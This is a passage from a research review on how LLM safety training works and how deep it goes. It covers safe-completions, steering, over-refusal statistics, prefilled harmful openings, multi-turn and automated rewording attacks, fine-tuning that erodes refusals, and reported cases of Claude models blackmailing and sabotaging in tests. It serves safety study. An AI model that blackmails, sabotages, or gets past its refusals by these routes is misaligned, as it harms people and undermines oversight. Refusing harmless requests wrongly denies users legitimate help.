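| GPT-5.2 alone | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna alone | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna inside DrugAgent | 1.3% | 8.7% |

All three models would get a harmlessness score of at least 97%, but only GPT-5.2 would get it by refusing. The other two gave many responses that were neither refusals nor harmful answers by the researchers' measures. Some may have redirected the user safely and others may have been incomplete or technically wrong, but the totals don't distinguish them. The researchers used a keyword search to count refusals and judge models to identify harm, so the search could also have missed politely worded refusals.

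Incompetence may be part of the explanation. With two other GPT models, DrugAgent lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by at least 30 points. Incompetence is also a poor safeguard. When GPT-5.2 ran inside DrugAgent, harmful answers rose from 1.3% to 50%. A model that gives a good safe answer has done what its developer wanted, but one that merely fails to help with a dangerous request may succeed after an upgrade.

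### Safe-completions

Giving credit for a good safe answer requires scoring the whole response. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes. The older model o3 had learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. It gave full calculations for lighting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

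In the first stage of the newer training, a reasoning model receives each request with the written safety policy for its subject and responds in one of three ways: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, or a refusal with reasons and safer alternatives. The model being trained then learns from these examples to produce such responses without seeing the policy.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and gets a reward for each:

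r = h × s

Here s is safety, from 0 for a serious violation of the policy to 1 for none, and h is helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn helpfulness by doing the task or by offering useful alternatives when the task itself is off limits. With invented marks, the reward works like this:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for something dangerous | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
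| Bare refusal of a dangerous request | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful, safe alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal of a harmless request | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Full answer to a harmless request | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Because the reward is the product of the two marks, a harmful answer or a stock refusal earns little. If the reward were the sum of the marks, the dangerous instructions and the bare refusal would earn 1.0 and 1.1, almost the same.

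OpenAI tested the method on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although those two differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, read pairs of answers to 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour, some harmless and some not.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
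|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe-completions | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons on helpfulness were ties. Because the reviewers judged both qualities on the same requests, the helpfulness gain can't have come from an easier set of tasks. Safety had less room to improve, since refusal training had already made the test model safe 87% of the time.

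The failures also became milder. Reviewers gave the worst safety rating to a third fewer answers from the test model and half as many from GPT-5 as from o3. On 620 requests related to biological risk, an automatic grader put 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers in the two most harmful categories, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But by OpenAI's automatic grading, the test model became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

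### Harmlessness on a budget

A crude push towards refusing raises a model's score much less when refusals of harmless requests count against it. Weidener and colleagues tried a system prompt that told models to decline anything that might help someone misuse biology, and to refuse when in doubt. On a subset of 36 requests, Amazon's Nova Pro went from refusing almost nothing to refusing 86.7%.

A third of those requests were benign, so even if the model refused every borderline and dual-use request, it must also have refused at least 60% of the benign ones to reach that total. Its J was therefore at most 0.40, yet its harmlessness score on the two riskier groups rose from about zero to at least 80%. Raising the score with a prompt took almost no effort, but much of the gain came from refusing legitimate work.

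Light-touch methods can still do well when they are better targeted. AlphaSteer's selective steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's J from 0.40 to 0.83, counting blocked attacks as refusals and using XSTest for the harmless requests. The small fine-tunes that taught reasons without stock refusals also kept over-refusal down. Both methods depend on the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The biology results suggest that this is harder when the harmless requests lie close to the boundary, since even developers with large safety teams make many mistakes there.

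Useful safe answers are harder to get with a light-touch method. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to produce them by steering alone. They had a model refuse the same harmful requests under two instructions, one asking for a bare refusal and the other for a reason and a safe alternative. The difference between the average activations under the two instructions gave a vector for offering alternatives. When a request's activations pointed towards refusal, the system added this vector together with an ordinary refusal vector. As the answer went on, the system weakened the refusal vector and strengthened the one for alternatives.

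For Llama-3.1-8B, which its developer had already trained for safety, the share of harmful requests that got a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. The share of safe XSTest requests it answered stayed at 93.6%, and its scores on two maths tests moved by less than half a point. Counting refusals would not have shown the improvement, because they hardly changed.

However, the responses became more dangerous. Among those that offered an alternative, the share with unsafe content rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Far more responses offered an alternative, so unsafe alternatives rose from about 2% to about 13% of all responses. Without the refusal vector, a quarter of the alternatives were unsafe. OpenAI's much more expensive training made responses more helpful without this loss of safety, though on different models and tests.

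Kwon and colleagues also did not measure how useful the alternatives were. GPT-4o checked whether an answer contained one and whether it was safe, so a stock suggestion could earn the same credit as advice fitted to the request. Steering brought no gain with Qwen2.5-7B, which offered a safe alternative 84.3% of the time without steering and 83.1% with it.

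## Methods that raised helpfulness more

URIAL reversed the usual order on one measure, mainly because the tuned model used for comparison was very cautious. A few other methods reverse it in their main results. Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, tested eight open models without training any of them. On average, they reported that helpfulness rose by 64.4% and honesty by 30%, while harmlessness rose by only 11.5%.

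SDA turns up the effect of a written instruction:

1. The model answers the request without the instruction, and GPT-4.1 gives the answer a score S of up to 100.
2. The score sets a strength, a = 2·[1 / (1 + e^(1 − 100/S)) − 0.5], which is 0 for a perfect answer and close to 1 for a very bad one.
3. For each token of a new answer, the model computes one set of probabilities with the instruction (P₂) and one without it (P₁). SDA exaggerates the difference between them.
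4. Where the instruction changes the probabilities a lot, SDA also makes the model stick more closely to the likeliest tokens.

The third step uses the formula

log P = log P₂ + k·a·(log P₂ − log P₁)

The main experiments set k to 2. If the first answer scores 50, a is about 0.46 and the instruction has about 1.9 times its normal effect. SDA therefore combines a prompt with a kind of steering applied to the output probabilities.

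### What the percentages measure

GPT-4.1 rated SDA's answer and the unmodified model's answer from 0 to 100, and a difference of one point or less counted as a tie. The reported gain is the net win rate:

(wins − losses) / all comparisons

If there were no ties, a gain of 64.4% would mean that SDA won 82% of the comparisons. The gain doesn't measure how much better the answers were, so SDA may have won by small margins.

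The helpfulness average covers only two tasks, replying to people who describe an emotional experience and summarising dialogues. The harmlessness average comes from two sets of harmful requests, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. On these requests, Xia and Deng also measured helpfulness, which the 64.4% leaves out. These are the average net win rates for each family of models, with all answers included:

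| Models | Empathy and summaries | Helpfulness on harmful requests | Harmlessness on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat (three sizes) | 59% | 49% | 7% |
| Vicuna (two sizes) | 54% | 19% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (three sizes) | 68% | 52% | 16% |

All eight models were already assistants, and Llama-2-chat refused almost every blunt harmful request in earlier tests. This leaves little room for a high net win rate. If a model already responds flawlessly to 90 of 100 harmful requests, a method that fixes the other ten makes every possible improvement, but its net win rate is only 10%. Xia and Deng published no average starting scores, so readers can't calculate how much of the possible improvement SDA achieved.

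The starting level explains the DeepSeek results less well. In the STAR-1 experiments, the three DeepSeek models gave safe answers to only 45% to 68% of harmful requests before safety training. The test requests were different, but SDA's 16% gain still looks small for models with so much room to improve. Some of that gain also didn't reflect better safety. On HarmfulQA, the 14B model's net win rate fell from 21.1% to −0.7% once the researchers excluded gibberish and irrelevant answers.

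The instructions are a better explanation. The extended version of *SDA* (2025) prints a separate instruction for each score. The harmlessness instruction mostly asks for respectful, inoffensive language and never tells the model to decline a dangerous request. The empathy instruction asks for "gentle, caring language", and the judge rated the answers on their tone and emotional sensitivity, so this instruction matched the judging criteria much more closely than the harmlessness one did.

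The two scores on harmful requests also come from different answers. The model wrote the answers scored for helpfulness under an instruction to avoid "overly cautious language" and give step-by-step guidance, and it wrote the answers scored for harmlessness under the harmlessness instruction. SDA's results therefore don't show that a single answer became both more helpful and safer, and some of the more helpful answers may have been more dangerous.

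### Aligner

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a small model to rewrite the answers of other models. It reads the request x and the first answer y₀, and learns to produce a corrected answer y_c by minimising

L = −log P(y_c | y₀, x)

GPT-4, Llama-2-chat 70B and human annotators wrote the corrections. In a warm-up stage, Aligner first learned to copy answers unchanged, so that it would later change only what needed correcting. The full training set had 50,000 examples, far more than a small fine-tune uses. But once trained, the same Aligner works on any model's answers, and the team tested it on eleven models.

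The 7-billion-parameter version raised helpfulness by 68.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% on average. These are also net win rates, and the helpfulness figure again covers only empathy and summaries. On the harmful requests, the same rewritten answers gained 21.9% in helpfulness, slightly less than in harmlessness. Most of the apparent reversal comes from measuring the two qualities on different requests.

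| Starting model | Empathy and summaries | Helpfulness on harmful requests | Harmlessness on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 89% | 37% | 59% |
| Vicuna-33B | 74% | 25% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 17% | 27% |
| Claude 2 | 50% | 64% | 36% |
| Beaver-7B | 91% | 15% | 9% |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 83% | −1% | 3% |
| Average of all eleven | 69% | 22% | 24% |

The size of the gain depends on the model's starting level. Harmlessness rose most for Alpaca, which had no safety training, and barely moved for Llama-2-chat 70B, which had a lot. Helpfulness on harmful requests rose most for Claude 2, whose original answers were very short. Aligner more than tripled their average length.

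The usual gap returned when Ji and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train other models on Aligner's corrections. Harmlessness rose by 60% to 64% on the harmful requests, but helpfulness rose by only 8% to 28%. The researchers explain that safety is easier to assess and that "simple rejection" is enough to improve it, which fits the view that refusing is an easy task.

One of the methods they compared with Aligner is a better example of a light-touch reversal. In self-critique, a model criticises and revises its own answer, with no extra training:

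| Model | Helpfulness on harmful requests | Harmlessness on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% |
| Alpaca2-7B | 30% | 14% |
| Beaver-7B | 13% | −12% |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 15% | 11% |

Helpfulness rose more than harmlessness for all four models, including Alpaca2-7B. The starting level can't explain this, since Alpaca2-7B had plenty of room to become safer. Aligner raised its harmlessness by 59% on the same requests. The method's aim is the likelier cause, because harmlessness rose more for every model except GPT-4 when the team instead used revision prompts from *Constitutional AI*, which are aimed largely at removing harmful content.

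### SHARD

*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of a method aimed at helpfulness on sensitive requests. It gives models written guidelines based partly on John Stuart Mill's principle that people may be restricted only to prevent harm to others. The model rewrites the request to remove the harmful part and keep any legitimate need behind it. It then rewrites its own first answer to meet that need safely.

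For the training stage, the researchers kept the rewritten answers that a judge model, Gemma 4, found more helpful than the originals. They then fine-tuned each model to give such answers directly. This took up to about 3,400 examples, but the rewriting also works without training, as a series of prompts. These are the results of the prompts alone on the English part of LinguaSafe, a set of mostly harmful requests:

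| Model | More helpful than the original | Less helpful | Tied on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 73.3% | 3.7% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 64.2% | 7.7% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.8% | 33.7% | 97.5% |
| Phi-4 | 46.2% | 19.7% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 37.3% | 96.1% |
| Mistral 24B | 41.0% | 35.4% | 97.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.0% | 58.0% | 90.6% |

Helpfulness rose for every model except Mistral 7B, which mostly repeated the pattern of its first answer. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B won 89.7% of helpfulness comparisons and lost 9.1%, but neither Mistral model showed a consistent gain. In a direct comparison, SHARD's answers beat those of models trained on 6,000 ordinary preference pairs for six of the seven models, so extra training alone doesn't account for the results.

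The gain depended on how harmful the request was. Averaged over the seven models, the prompts' net win rate was −0.1% on benign requests, −2.5% on mildly sensitive ones, 24% on moderately harmful ones and 42% on highly harmful ones. The original models usually refused the most harmful requests, so their helpfulness on those requests started about as low as it could. Their harmlessness was already high, and SHARD wasn't designed to raise it. This reverses the usual gap, with helpfulness as both the target and the score that started low.

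A tie on harmlessness shows only that the new answer was no worse than the old one. Manoranjan and colleagues therefore had a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, check the fine-tuned models' answers, and it rated 91.5% to 100% of them safe. For Mistral 7B, the safe share on the most harmful requests rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, which cut the unsafe share by 44%.

Refusal counts would leave out much of this behaviour. When asked about the process for "terminating people I don't like", the fine-tuned Phi-4 apologised, then explained how to dismiss an employee properly. A refusal classifier counted the answer as compliance, but Llama Guard 3 rated it safe. The fine-tuned models refused between 81.5% and 95.5% of XSTest's 200 unsafe questions, and Llama Guard 3 rated nearly all of their other answers safe.

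Gemma 4 both chose the training examples and judged the results, so the models could have learned to produce answers that Gemma 4 rates highly. Two other judge models agreed with it on 74% to 92% of helpfulness comparisons, and differed mainly in that they called fewer ties. In a check of 50 comparisons, Gemma 4 matched the majority of human raters about three-quarters of the time. The gain is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

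### Ability or presentation

Higher helpfulness ratings in these studies seldom mean that a model can solve harder problems. In one SDA example, a user says they live in an isolated area with only animals for friends. Llama-2's original answer lists ten activities, including stargazing and exploring abandoned places. SDA's answer begins "Dear one", acknowledges the person's loneliness and asks how they feel. The change is almost entirely in tone, though it may well make the reply better for a lonely person.

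Aligner's gains were also modest on tasks with checkable answers. The 7B version raised scores by an average of 2.9% on a coding test, 1.9% on a general knowledge exam and 5.8% on a maths test. The average gain was 14.4% on MT-Bench, where a judge rates the answers. Aligner's smallest version raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 55.0% to 58.3% on AlpacaEval, a judged comparison that adjusts for length. That is about 7% of the possible improvement, far less than a net win rate of 68.9% might suggest.

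Length and the quirks of one judge don't fully explain the ratings, however. Aligner made Llama-2-chat 70B's answers about a quarter shorter on average. Human raters in a blind test also found gains close to those GPT-4 found as a judge. For the helpfulness of GPT-4's own answers, the human raters found a gain of 14.0% and GPT-4 found 12.5%. But style can sway people too, as the votes on Chatbot Arena showed, so their agreement with GPT-4 doesn't prove that the content improved.

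SHARD changed content more than the other two methods because it often replaced a refusal with information. One of its losses suggests that the judge noticed whether a response gave information. Asked how to set up a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, the original Mistral 24B declined and then listed ethical hacking courses and practice platforms. The SHARD version declined and offered only vague help with cybersecurity, and the judge preferred the original. The model already had the information, so the rewriting changed how much of it the user received.

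Training on human choices about helpfulness can itself teach a taste for presentation. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* tested 54 small preference models, built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on pairs of answers. In the adversarial parts of one test, LLMBar, the worse answer looks more helpful than it is. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model preferred the right answer:

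| Test | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, four adversarial sets | 64–74% | 21–41% |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | 44% | 61% |
| AlpacaEval, easy pairs | 18% | 87% |
| XSTest, refusal is right | 99% | 12% |
| XSTest, answering is right | 6% | 91% |

The helpfulness-trained models did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs, so they often preferred whichever answer looked better. The paper suggests that harmlessness training makes preference models harder to mislead. If so, the training teaches them more than the style of a refusal.

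The other rows suggest a simpler explanation, that harmlessness-trained models may just reject answers that look forthcoming. This would raise their scores whenever the forthcoming answer is the wrong one. These models chose the worse answer in 82% of the easy AlpacaEval pairs and nearly always chose a refusal on XSTest, whether or not it was right. If two models had exactly opposite preferences, their scores would add up to 100% on every test, and on these tests the sums range from 86% to 110%.

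The difference is much smaller on tests where looking helpful matters less. Models trained for harmlessness picked the more factual answer 33% of the time, against 28% for those trained for helpfulness, but they did worse on maths, scoring 35% against 40%. This is only weak evidence that harmlessness data teach more than style, and the models were far smaller than those in current use.

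## How deep cheaply induced safety goes

Most harmlessness tests give a model one harmful request and check its written answer. A model can pass them even if its safe behaviour covers only the first few words of an answer. Later training may also erode the behaviour, or the behaviour may not carry over to situations unlike the test, such as long tasks with tools. Researchers call safety shallow in each of these cases, but a model can have one of these weaknesses without the others.

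### The opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) measured how far into an answer safety training affects the model's output. It compared the base and fully tuned versions of Llama-2-7B (2023) and Gemma-7B (2024). On 330 harmful requests, the tuned Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the tuned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

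The researchers then put refusal openings at the start of the base models' answers and let the models continue. These were the shares of harmful answers:

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Base model, "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| Base model, "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Base model, "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| Base model, "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
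| Fully tuned model, none | 0% | 2.1% |

Starting responses with a five-word refusal gave the Llama base model 97% of the safety gain from full tuning, and made the Gemma base model slightly safer than its tuned version. This worked without tuning because, in ordinary text, people who refuse to help seldom go on to help anyway. The test didn't include harmless requests, but Olmo-3-7B also refused those when its responses started with "I'm sorry".

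To find out whether tuned models rely on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer y to each request x. At each position k, they measured how far the tuned model's predictions for the next token were from the base model's:

D(k) = KL( p_tuned(· | x, y before k) ‖ p_base(· | x, y before k) )

With both models given the same harmful text at each point, the difference between them was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Lin and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the tuned model's own answers, but testing on harmful answers shows what the tuned model would do if it started to write one.

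The chance of a harmful answer is the chance of its first token multiplied by the chance of the rest given that token. Suppose that tuning lowers the chance of the first token from 0.5 to 0.001 and changes nothing else. Harmful answers become 500 times rarer, but after that first token, the model is as likely to finish the answer as it was before tuning. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the tuned Llama went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time, and when given forty, it did so 57.0% of the time.

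Qi and colleagues think ordinary training leaves this gap because it hardly ever includes answers that start badly. People don't write example answers that begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own answers, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, there are almost no bad starts left to penalise. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues describe the same concentration in early positions in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*.

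### Learning to recover from a bad start

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the tuned Llama on answers that start badly and then recover. In one example, the answer gives the first step of a dangerous procedure, then breaks off and refuses. They used 256 harmful requests. Half the time the answer was an ordinary refusal, and otherwise the refusal came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. They also included ordinary instructions, paired with the model's original answers, to keep its other behaviour the same.

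| Test | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad start of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Bad start of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text optimised to defeat refusals | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The first two tests closely resemble the training, so the other two are better evidence that the model became more robust. The win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and scores changed by at most 1.3 points on five tests that have answer keys. None of these six tests measures over-refusal.

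After this training, the differences between the tuned model and the base model also extended much further into harmful answers. Qi and colleagues point out that KL divergence shows that two models differ but not which is safer, so the tests of behaviour were also needed.

### Deciding before answering

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the concentration of safety in the early positions of an answer instead of trying to spread it through the whole answer. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. In the simplest version, reinforcement learning rewards the model if the decision is right for the conversation and a reply follows it. The harmful training conversations spread a request over several turns, so no single message looks alarming.

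The researchers tested the format both as a prompt alone and after training. Both starting models were already fully tuned assistants. XSB is a second set of safe requests that models tend to refuse.

| Model | Safe answers under multi-turn attack | XSTest over-refusal | XSB over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| With the prompt | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
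| With the prompt and training | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| With the prompt | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| With the prompt and training | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

The prompt alone accounted for 21% of the total safety gain for Llama and 54% for Qwen. Part of the gain came from refusing more requests in general. Qwen's safety score rose by 47 points in all, and its refusals of safe XSB requests rose by 41.

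Ma and colleagues also measured the difference between the prompted and trained versions token by token. The difference was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded during the reply. Training had therefore mainly changed a short stretch of text, as in the older models, but this stretch contained a judgement about the user's intentions instead of a stock apology.

The decision strongly affected the reply. When the researchers forced the model to write "refuse", the reply was safe every time, even before training. When they left out the decision line and kept the assessment, the trained Llama was less safe than the original against human-written attacks. Overwriting the decision could make replies safer or less safe, so a wrong decision can still undo much of the benefit, even though the researchers say their design removes the single weak point of an opening refusal.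 Training did also make the reply itself harder to shift.

Some training for reasoning models changes more of the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that the trained model differs greatly from the starting model on safety questions, throughout the reasoning and the final answer, but very little on general questions.

### Whether refusals survive later training

A little further fine-tuning can erode a model's refusals, even when the new data is harmless. Qi and colleagues trained the tuned Llama to summarise dialogues, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, while training on school maths raised it only to 3.3%. Gemma's rate stayed below 3% in all three cases. Training on data chosen to undo refusals weakened them far more in both models.

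The largest changes were again in the first few tokens, so the researchers designed a fine-tuning method that limits how far those tokens can move. Each token in the training data normally pulls the model towards predicting it. The new method multiplies that pull by

w = 2 / (1 + e^(β·d))

where d is the logarithm of how many times likelier the token has become since fine-tuning began. At the start d is zero and w is 1. As the token becomes likelier, the pull weakens, and it weakens faster if β is large. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. By the time a token is ten times likelier than at the start, its pull has fallen to 48% in first position and 2% in the next four, but only to 89% later in the answer.

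With this limit, the model gave harmful answers 3.2% of the time after training on dialogue summaries, and its summaries were nearly as good as without the limit. Across three kinds of data designed to undo refusals, the rate of harmful answers was 80% to 91% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2% to 11% with the limit. The method works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses to use it, so it is better suited to models that a company fine-tunes for its customers than to models anyone can download.

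Training a model on examples of recovering from a bad start to an answer gave it little protection against later fine-tuning. It lost slightly less safety than the original model when fine-tuned on harmless data, but harmful data still undid its refusals. Safety that extends further into an answer may therefore be almost as easy to train away as safety that affects only the opening.

Varying the wording of refusals may make them sturdier. If nearly every refusal in the training data begins with the same word, each example pushes the model's activations in much the same direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measured the variety of first words as

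variety = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first word)

This measure is 1 if all refusals begin the same way and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. Labunets trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using between one and sixteen different first words, and compared them when each refused about 60% of the questions. Versions with more varied openings kept more of their refusals when Labunets interfered with the activations that drive refusal. This is only indirect evidence about later training, because Labunets tampered with a running model rather than training it further, and it covers one small model.

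Kutasov and colleagues tested whether safety training lasts through a developer's own later training. Models first trained on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude kept their advantage over the other models throughout a later stage of reinforcement learning. But that stage used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage would survive training that works against harmlessness.

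Later training can make a prompt, a reranking step or a steering vector useless even though it can't erase them, because they depend on how the model responds. For example, URIAL's prompt had almost no effect on the copy of Llama-2-chat that had stopped refusing harmful requests.

### From chat to tools

Many assistants now work as agents that can send messages, look up records or make payments. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether refusals in chat carry over to such actions. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave them to five open models with and without tools. A program checked each tool call for twenty forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data. The last three columns cover only requests that the model had refused in chat:

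| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, all system prompts | Neutral system prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused about the same number of requests in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to carry out a refused request once it had tools. Command R's low rate is weak evidence of safety, because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe. The tools may not be the only cause of the difference between chat and tool use, since the tool versions of the requests were also reworded to name specific tools.

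The safety prompt helped every model, and helped Gemma and Llama a great deal, so a light-touch method can reduce harmful actions as well as harmful text. Steering worked less well because it stopped nearly all unsafe calls only at strengths that also stopped ordinary tool use or garbled the output.

A model can also refuse in words while it carries out the action. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages and asked them to use a given page for something harmful. The models wrote a refusal alongside about a third of the resulting tool calls. Counting only tool calls would be just as misleading, because Mistral-7B made a call for 7.8% of the harmful requests but gave a harmful answer to 67.2%, mostly from its training.

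Nawal and colleagues then fine-tuned models on refusals in plain text. In three cases, the model made fewer harmful tool calls, though still some, and kept using the tool for harmless requests. They ran each version only once, but the result suggests that refusals learned in text can carry over to actions.

Some newer models are better at continuing to refuse harmful requests when run inside an agent, at least when nobody tries to trick them. When Lee and colleagues put GPT-6-Luna inside five chemistry and biology agents, its rate of harmful answers to plainly worded requests hardly changed. They then used an automated attack that reworded each request in response to the model's replies. The attack succeeded 2% of the time against GPT-6-Luna alone and 8% to 30% against the agents. For GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. The 2021 prompt failed against live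 attackers in much the same way.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that refusals learned in text don't always carry over when current frontier models control a robot. The study tested only one wording of each task, with few trials. Its refusal rates may also be too high, because models may refuse more often when they recognise a test.

Safe behaviour may also be harder to learn in agents than in chat. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained models to imitate either a teacher that did tasks safely or one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. The paper attributes this to the complex relation between a task and the safe way to do it.

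This finding limits how much the ease of refusing can explain, because an agent with a legitimate task has to find a safe way to complete it, and the safe way differs from task to task. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents on a mixture of harmful tasks, harmless tasks, and tasks with both safe and unsafe solutions, so that they can't rely on superficial cues.

### Teaching principles

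Kutasov and colleagues blame gaps in chat-based safety training for the blackmail and sabotage they saw in Claude 4 models. Nearly all the harmlessness exercises Anthropic used to train those models were conversations without tools. When the researchers later added tool descriptions to the same kind of exercise, the models improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, even though the requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful.

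Training on situations very similar to the tests lowered the rate of misbehaviour on those tests but not on a broader set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had none. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have overestimated how safe Sonnet 4.5 was.

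General material carried over better. Training on documents about Claude's principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Some of the good behaviour seems to depend on the character the model plays. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

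A model's earlier training can also affect what it learns from fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of good behaviour before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had described. The same small set of examples may therefore generalise broadly in one model but only narrowly in another.

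### Does cheap mean shallow?

The tuned Llama and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues studied had been through their developers' full training, so safety can be shallow even after extensive training. Labunets found something similar in the published stages of OLMo-2. The base model refused few of 60 harmful requests, but after the first stage of assistant training it refused nearly all. Interfering with the activations behind refusal removed more refusals after the later stages than after the first. Further training evidently didn't make the refusals harder to remove, but because the stages used different data and methods, this doesn't show that it weakened them.

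Light-touch methods can also affect an answer well past its opening words. The recovery training used only 256 harmful requests. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes a method that adjusts answers while the model runs, without retraining it, and finds that the difference from the original model is spread evenly over all positions. This doesn't prove that a model would recover from a bad start. Prompts and some forms of steering also act on every token of an answer.

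A light-touch method may also draw on a real ability to recognise harm, as safety prompts and the ten-example fine-tune seemed to do. If the method connects refusal to that ability, it should work on many requests unlike the examples, but if it teaches only a stock opening, its effect may end with the first sentence. We can't tell which has happened from a harmlessness score, or from the retrained output layer's success on blunt requests, since getting the opening words right may have been enough to succeed on those.

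A model can also recognise harm but fail to act on it in a new setting. In four of the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, activity along the refusal direction was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most of those cases, the model made no call instead of a safer one. Weaker activity therefore only partly explains the unsafe calls.

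*EvalSafetyGap*, the survey that warns against seeing all safety as a filter added to the end of a model, accepts that the safety of the models Qi and colleagues tested depended heavily on the first tokens of their responses. But it says this doesn't establish that all tuned models share the same shallow structure.

None of these studies runs the same depth test on a lightly tuned and a fully tuned version of one base model. Qi and colleagues came close when they gave base models a refusal opening, but they didn't test whether those models could recover from a harmful one. Ma and colleagues compared a prompt with training on the same model, but that model had already had its developer's safety training. A direct test would apply URIAL's prompt, a small safety fine-tune and the developer's full tuning separately to one base model, give each version the same harmful openings, and count how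 often it recovers.
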